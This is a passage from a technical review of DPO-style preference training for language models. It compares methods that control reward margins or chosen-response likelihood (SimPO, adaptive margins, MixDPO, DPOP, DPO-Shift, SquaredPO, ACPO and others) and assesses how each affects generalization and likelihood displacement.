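Model 1 strongly favours C, but the other models do not, so C has a final probability of 0.24. Barla and colleagues prove that, with high probability, PEPO's shortfall against any comparison policy shrinks at least as fast as $\sqrt{C^\pi/N}$ for $N$ pairs, up to factors that depend on the numbers of prompts and responses and the range of rewards. A poorly covered alternative no longer weakens the guarantee against a well-covered policy.

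The theorem applies only to the tabular case, in which a model learns about each prompt and response separately. The required number of models grows with the number of possible responses, and is 43 for one prompt with 100 responses and 95% confidence. The theorem does not explain the encouraging results of the main experiments, in which two or three 7- or 8-billion-parameter models were enough to make the win rate level off where DPO's fell. The models' predictions were combined token by token as an approximation.

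Real models share weights across responses and, in this method, all start from the same reference model. If they all raise the probability of the same bad response, taking the lowest of their probabilities offers little protection. Barla and colleagues leave open whether a DPO-like method can have a comparable guarantee for general models when the data distribution is unknown.

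## What happens when the margin or the chosen likelihood is controlled directly

In an ordinary training run, the margin, the log-probability of the chosen responses and the distance from the reference model all change together, so it is hard to tell which of them affects generalization. Modified training methods can help separate them because each changes one part of the procedure. This evidence is imperfect because a new loss usually also changes how far the model moves, and because most of the evidence comes from the methods' inventors.

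### A larger target margin

SimPO subtracts a constant target $\gamma$ from its length-normalised margin. Meng, Xia and Chen found that models trained with a larger $\gamma$ ranked more held-out pairs correctly by SimPO's own reward, but gave chosen responses a lower average log-probability. They also measured the win rate on AlpacaEval 2, where a language model compares answers to 805 prompts with those of a GPT-4 model. As $\gamma$ grew, this win rate rose and then fell, so ranking kept improving after the generated text had started to get worse.

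This test doesn't isolate the effect of the margin's size. A higher target also keeps the weight on each pair high for longer, so the model changes more in the same number of steps.

### Targets that follow the strength of a preference

Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences*, set a separate target for each pair without asking annotators for ratings. An annotator looks at two preference pairs and says which preference is stronger. The loss then requires the stronger pair to have a larger reward margin than the weaker one:

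$$-\log\sigma\big(m_{\text{strong}} - \mathrm{clip}_{[0,10]}(m_{\text{weak}})\big).$$

Training treats $m_{\text{weak}}$ as a constant, because the model could otherwise reduce the loss by ranking the weaker pair wrongly. If the stronger pair has a margin of 3 and the weaker pair has a margin of 2, the stronger pair's weight is $\sigma(2-3)=0.27$, compared with 0.05 under plain DPO.

Only the stronger pair receives a gradient, so the way pairs are matched affects how often each one is updated. In the *iterative* variant, every pair appears equally often as the stronger one. The *random* variant matches pairs at random, so a pair stronger than 90% of the others gets nine times as many updates as one stronger than 10%.

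Chittepu and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B on comparisons derived from UltraFeedback's ratings. They used a larger reward model to compare the trained model's responses with those from plain DPO.

| Method | Ranking accuracy by reward, UltraFeedback test set | RewardBench | Win rate against DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 71.2% | 75.5% | – |
| DPO, fixed target of 1 | 71.2% | 75.8% | 54.9% |
| DPO, target from ratings | 71.9% | 77.5% | 61.3% |
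| Adaptive target, iterative | 80.0% | 76.7% | 57.8% |
| Adaptive target, random | 71.1% | 78.9% | 62.4% |

The iterative adaptive variant is almost nine points more accurate than the random one at classifying test pairs, but the random one produces better responses. With Llama-3.1-8B, the iterative variant also had higher accuracy (82% vs. 71%) but a lower win rate (56% vs. 63%).

To explain the reversal, Chittepu and colleagues prove a bound for linear scorers. With $\gamma_i$ for the target of pair $i$ and the symbols of the earlier margin bound, the error rate on new pairs is, with probability at least $1-\delta$, at most

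$$\frac{1}{n\ln 2}\sum_i\ln\big(1+e^{\gamma_i-m_i}\big)+\frac{2rL}{n}\sqrt{\sum_i\frac{1}{\gamma_i^2}}+\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(2/\delta)}{n}}.$$

If every target equals $\rho$, the second term is $2rL/(\rho\sqrt n)$, as in the earlier bound. Small targets contribute most to this term. If 10% of the pairs have a target of 0.1 and the rest have a target of 1, the term is 3.3 times as large as it would be if every target were 1. The random variant trains less on weak preferences, so its second term should be smaller, and the paper concludes that this variant should generalize better, especially to unfamiliar data.

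That conclusion doesn't follow. This bound, like the earlier margin bounds, does not cover unfamiliar data such as RewardBench or generated text. On the UltraFeedback test set, which resembles the training data most closely, the variant with the looser bound is more accurate. The loss also allows a target of zero, which makes the second term infinite.

The iterative variant ranks more of the weak preferences correctly but more of the strong ones wrongly. Accuracy rises because weak preferences are common in the test set. Chittepu and colleagues hypothesize that mistakes about clearly bad responses probably do more harm when the model writes its own responses.

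In a more realistic test, GPT-4.1-mini supplied the comparisons for 5,000 pairs. The random variant ranked the test pairs about as accurately as DPO (63.0% and 62.8%) but won 62.2% of the comparisons of generated responses, so generating better text did not require ranking the test pairs more accurately.

### Close pairs and clear pairs

Developers can also control margins by choosing which pairs to train on. Many discard pairs whose two responses have similar ratings, on the theory that the preference labels on these pairs are mostly noise. Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found some support for this in *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*. They trained Llama-3-8B with DPO on three subsets of 5,000 UltraFeedback pairs, and results on AlpacaEval 2 got worse as the rating gap narrowed.

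The MixDPO method first runs DPO on the clearer pairs, from the widest rating gap to the narrowest. It then trains the model to imitate only the chosen responses from the 7,387 pairs with the smallest gaps. Its length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 14.4%, compared with 9.4% for DPO. In an ablation, imitation in the last stage gave a higher corrected win rate than continuing with DPO or dropping the close pairs.

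The gain depends on which pairs are used for imitation. The corrected win rate fell to 3.8% when Pang and colleagues extended imitation to about half the dataset, and to 8.7% when they exchanged the closest tenth of the pairs with the next-closest tenth. MixDPO also did worse than DPO with Llama-3-8B on Arena-Hard, another benchmark of open-ended prompts (16.6% against 20.4%). The method ignores the rejected response of a close pair, so its gain shows that the chosen responses are useful examples but doesn't show that the comparisons are informative.

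Best-of-$N$ sampling takes the opposite approach and produces clear pairs. One samples $N$ responses, takes the best as chosen and pairs it with a random one of the others or with the worst. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, work out which reward function such data teach. Let $F(y)$ be the share of sampled responses that are no better than $y$. If the rejected response is an independent sample and no single response is common, the ideal reward margin between $y$ and $y'$ is approximately

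$$(N-1)\,\ln\frac{F(y)}{F(y')}.$$

For responses at the 90th and 45th percentiles, this target margin is 0.7 at $N=2$ and 10.4 at $N=16$. For responses at the 95th and 90th percentiles, it is only 0.8 at $N=16$, because few samples fall between them.

A wider target margin makes a ranking easier to learn from few pairs, because it takes larger errors in the estimated rewards to reverse the ranking. Increasing $N$ widens the margin but also narrows the range of comparisons, which lowers what the earlier study of pairwise data calls connectivity. For example, both responses in a pair are below the median only if all $N$ samples are, which happens once in 4 pairs at $N=2$ and once in 65,536 at $N=16$.

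In synthetic data, a large $N$ gave better reward models when there were few pairs, but with 131,072 pairs, models trained with $N=2$ were up to 10 points more accurate than those trained with $N=8$. With UltraFeedback prompts and responses from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small $N$ matched a large $N$ as the dataset grew but did not do better. In this setting, 8,192 pairs at $N=2$ gave results as good as 2,048 pairs at $N=16$ and needed half as many generated responses.

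The most useful comparisons also depended on the task. For a reward model that judges safety, Pukdee and colleagues improved accuracy by sampling more low-scoring responses and reduced it by sampling more high-scoring ones. For grade-school mathematics, extra top-scoring responses also reduced accuracy, probably because they left fewer plausible but wrong solutions to learn from. All these experiments trained linear heads on frozen representations, so they don't show how these sampling choices would affect generated text.

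### Extra weight on the chosen response

Three early remedies for likelihood displacement change the loss so that it no longer depends on the margin alone. DPOP, by Pal and colleagues, adds a penalty when the chosen response becomes less probable than it was under the reference model:

$$-\log\sigma\left(m-\beta\lambda\max\Big(0,\;\log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)}\Big)\right).$$

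*Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, from 2024, adds a supervised term to the DPO loss:

$$-\log\sigma(m)-\frac{\alpha}{|y^+|}\log\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x).$$

DPO-Shift, by Yang, Jiang and colleagues, reduces the reward of the rejected response by a factor $f$ below 1:

$$-\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^+\mid x)}-f\,\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}\right).$$

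In the earlier toy example, Policies 1 and 2 have the same DPO loss, but the chosen response gains probability only under Policy 1. At $\beta=1$, all three remedies favour Policy 1:

| Loss | Policy 1 | Policy 2 |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.033 | 0.033 |
| DPOP, $\lambda=5$ | 0.033 | 0.131 |
| DPO with supervised term, $\alpha=1$ | 0.54 | 1.24 |
| DPO-Shift, $f=0.5$ | 0.139 | 0.191 |

They also change the ratio of the push on the chosen response to the push on the rejected one. In an earlier example, this ratio had to be between 1.25 and 1.8 for the chosen response to rise and the rejected one to fall. In DPO-Shift, the ratio is constant at $1/f$, which is only 1.05 at $f=0.95$. In DPOP, it is $1+\lambda$ while the chosen response is below its reference probability, and 1 otherwise.

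With the supervised term, the ratio rises during training. For a 200-token response with $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.1$, it goes from 1.1 at the start to about 2 when the reward margin reaches 3, because the DPO term's weight in the gradient shrinks as the margin grows while the supervised term's weight stays constant. For the pair in that example, both responses would become less likely early in training and more likely later.

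The supervised term helped in mathematics. *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization* trained Llama-2-70B-Chat on its own correct and incorrect solutions to grade-school math problems from GSM8K. After one round, the model solved 73.1% of the test problems with the term and 61.8% without it. The chosen solutions became more probable with the term and less probable without it. Pal and colleagues also reported that DPOP did better than DPO on mathematical pairs that differ by only a few edits.

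Yang and colleagues found that DPO-Shift made chosen responses more probable than DPO did, but reduced reward margins. With a suitable factor, the DPO-Shift model still gave better chat responses than the DPO model.

Pang and colleagues compared several remedies on open-ended chat, using Llama-3-8B and UltraFeedback. DPO reached a length-corrected win rate of 9.4% on AlpacaEval 2. DPOP reached only 4.5% and DPO with a supervised term 4.3%, barely above the model's 3.7% before preference training. Removing the 10% of pairs with the highest CHES scores, which predict displacement, gave 8.1%, and removing half gave 6.2%. These methods were baselines for MixDPO and may have needed more tuning, but the gaps to DPO are large.

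### A penalty that is smallest at the reference

Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, trace displacement to the KL penalty in DPO's derivation. They replace it with a general penalty

$$\sum_y\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,f(t_y),\qquad t_y=\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}.$$

The implicit reward then becomes $\beta f'(t)$. For the KL divergence, $f(t)=t\ln t$, and the reward is DPO's log-ratio plus a constant that cancels.

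They prove that exactly the same loss follows from a penalty that counts only responses in the dataset. Under this weaker penalty, suppose some response outside the data has a reward at least as high as those in it. The optimal policy then gives each response in the data at most $c$ times its reference probability, where $c\le1$ is the point at which $f$ is smallest. For the KL divergence, $c=1/e\approx0.37$, so every response in the data loses at least 63% of its probability. A function whose minimum is at 1 or above avoids this conclusion. Pipano and colleagues choose $f(t)=\tfrac12(\ln t)^2$, with its minimum at 1, and call the resulting loss SquaredPO. Its reward is

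$$\beta\,\frac{\ln t}{t}.$$

They present the condition as necessary for preventing displacement but do not prove that it is sufficient, and the toy example suggests that it isn't. At $\beta=0.01$, SquaredPO's loss is 0.44 for Policy 1 and 0.21 for Policy 2, so it favours Policy 2, under which the chosen response loses probability. Policy 2 has the lower loss because the reward of a rejected response falls extremely fast as its probability shrinks.

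SquaredPO therefore also stops changing the responses' probabilities early. If the chosen response stays at its reference probability, reaching a reward margin of 5 at $\beta=0.01$ requires the rejected response's log-probability to fall by 4.7 nats, compared with 500 under DPO. SquaredPO may therefore reduce displacement largely because it changes the model less.

The experiments fit this reading. Pipano and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on Reddit summaries for four epochs, using small adapters instead of updating all the weights. Chosen responses still lost probability under SquaredPO, but far less than under DPO. Under DPO, 99.6% of the chosen responses that fell in the first epoch kept falling in each of the next three, compared with 4.2% under SquaredPO. These are the win rates against the model before training:

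| Epochs | SquaredPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.8% | 51.8% |
| 2 | 50.6% | 45.0% |
| 4 | 51.0% | 34.7% |

SquaredPO avoids DPO's decline but hardly improves on the starting model. After one epoch, the two methods scored nearly the same on AlpacaEval 2 (29.2% and 29.6%, corrected for length). The main tests used only one model and one dataset. They also used standard DPO settings, so tuning might help SquaredPO.

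### Separate control of the two responses

Chen and colleagues also propose *reward calibration*, which keeps the ratio of the two pushes inside the range they derived. At each step, it rescales the pushes so that their ratio equals $\|g^-\|/\|g^+\|$, the middle of the range on a logarithmic scale. In the earlier example, that ratio is 1.5, so the rescaled step raises the chosen log-probability by 1 unit and lowers the rejected one by 1.5. To save time, they estimate the gradient lengths from the output layer alone and smooth the estimates over steps.

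Calibration made training follow the intended pattern more often in models from Pythia-410M to Mistral-7B, while margins continued to grow. Its effect on benchmarks varied:

| Model and loss | Average score without calibration | With calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, DPO | 24.3 | 36.4 |
| Mistral-7B, SimPO | 36.4 | 36.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, DPO | 44.8 | 45.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, SimPO | 45.5 | 45.8 |

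The 12-point gain looks doubtful. Without calibration, the Mistral DPO model scored near chance on two multiple-choice benchmarks, yet it solved 37.6% of GSM8K problems, almost as many as the calibrated model (38.2%). A different loss, DDRO, produced exactly the same scores on three of the six benchmarks when uncalibrated. A fault in the evaluation could explain these scores better than displacement could. The chat result on AlpacaEval 2 is more encouraging, with a judge preferring the calibrated Pythia-2.8B DPO model to the uncalibrated one on 70.6% of prompts.

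Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ACPO*, apply a similar idea to models that answer questions about images. They argue that when a correct description loses probability, the model relies more on what is usual in text and invents objects. Their loss multiplies only the rejected reward by a changing factor $\hat a$:

$$-\log\sigma\big(r^+-\hat a\,r^-\big),\qquad \hat a=\frac{r^+-0.1\,(|y^+|+|y^-|)}{r^-},$$

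where $r^+$ and $r^-$ are the implicit rewards. Training treats $\hat a$ as a constant and keeps it between 0.3 and 0.95. The target margin grows with the length of the responses. With 250 tokens in total it is 25, so a pair with rewards of 10 and −20 has exceeded it, and the push on the rejected response drops to 75% of the push on the chosen one.

The comparison of ACPO with DPO comes closer than most of these studies to changing the chosen likelihood while leaving the margin alone. At the end of training, the chosen reward was about 10 under ACPO and 2 under DPO, while the reward margins were about 30 and 27. On POPE, which tests whether a model reports objects that aren't in the image, InternVL3-14B scored 88.5 before preference training, 89.2 with ACPO, 86.9 with DPO and 89.0 with DPO-Shift. On a test of instruction following, ACPO scored 0.57 and DPO 0.50.

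The DPO run did not show likelihood displacement as Razin and colleagues define it, though. The chosen reward of 2 was positive, which means the chosen responses were still more probable than at the start, even though their probability had fallen from an earlier peak. Huang and colleagues tested two sizes of one model on a private dataset of 320,000 pairs, so others can't readily repeat the test.

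### Damping the squeezing effect

Sharpness-aware minimisation changes the optimiser instead of the loss. It shifts the weights slightly in the direction that raises the loss fastest, computes the gradient there, and applies that gradient to the original weights. This favours solutions around which the loss is flat. Luo and colleagues shift only the output layer, which adds almost no computation.

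If the shift has the right sign, it counters the growth along high-curvature directions that is thought to cause squeezing. It multiplies the growth along a direction with curvature $\lambda$ by $1-c\lambda$, where $c$ depends on the size of the shift. In the earlier example, setting $c=1$ cuts the growth per step from 4.7% to 2.5% in the direction with curvature 0.47 and leaves it at about 0.15% in the direction with curvature 0.015. A shift with the wrong sign makes squeezing worse.

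In GPT-2 and Pythia-2.8B, the method raised the probability of chosen responses, slowed the fall in the probability of rejected ones, and stopped the probability of the most confident responses from growing. Luo and colleagues report consistent gains over DPO with Pythia-2.8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2B-IT.

### Where preventing displacement helps

The table compares each method with DPO, except where it says otherwise.

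| Method | Margin | Chosen likelihood | Held-out results | Main tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimPO, higher target | wider | lower | ranking better; win rate up, then down | chat |
| Adaptive targets | wider for strong preferences | not reported | better ranking or better text, depending on the variant | two Llama models, one dataset |
| MixDPO | not reported | not reported | mostly better; worse on Arena-Hard with Llama | chat, mainly UltraFeedback |
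| Best-of-$N$, larger $N$ | wider target | not applicable | better ranking with few pairs | reward models only |
| DPOP | penalised if the chosen response falls | higher | better in mathematics, worse in one chat test | mathematics, chat |
| Supervised term | still grows | higher | better in mathematics, worse in one chat test | mathematics, chat |
| DPO-Shift | narrower | higher | better in chat and on POPE | chat, images |
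| SquaredPO | not reported | falls less | no late decline; otherwise level | one model, one dataset |
| Reward calibration | still grows | falls less often | from no change to large gains | three model families |
| ACPO | similar | higher | better on invented objects | one model family, private data |
| Sharpness-aware training | not reported | higher | reported gains | three models |

Preventing displacement does not reliably improve generalization. It seems to help most when few responses are acceptable and the rejected response closely resembles the chosen one, as in step-by-step mathematics or image descriptions with one wrong object. Training on pairs of refusals is similar, and both data filtering and a supervised term stopped refusal rates from falling there. Results in open-ended chat are mixed, which makes sense if much of the lost probability goes to other good answers.

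Results for the same models on different tasks weakly support the same conclusion. Pang and colleagues tested models trained with CPO, a loss that includes a supervised term on the chosen response. CPO's length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2 were lower than DPO's, at 4.3% against 9.4% for Llama-3-8B and 4.0% against 5.1% for Mistral-7B. Its GSM8K scores were higher, at 54.5% against 52.5% for Llama-3-8B and 35.5% against 30.5% for Mistral-7B. The GSM8K scores are all multiples of half a point, which suggests a sample of only 200 problems and a sampling error of about 3.5 points for each score.
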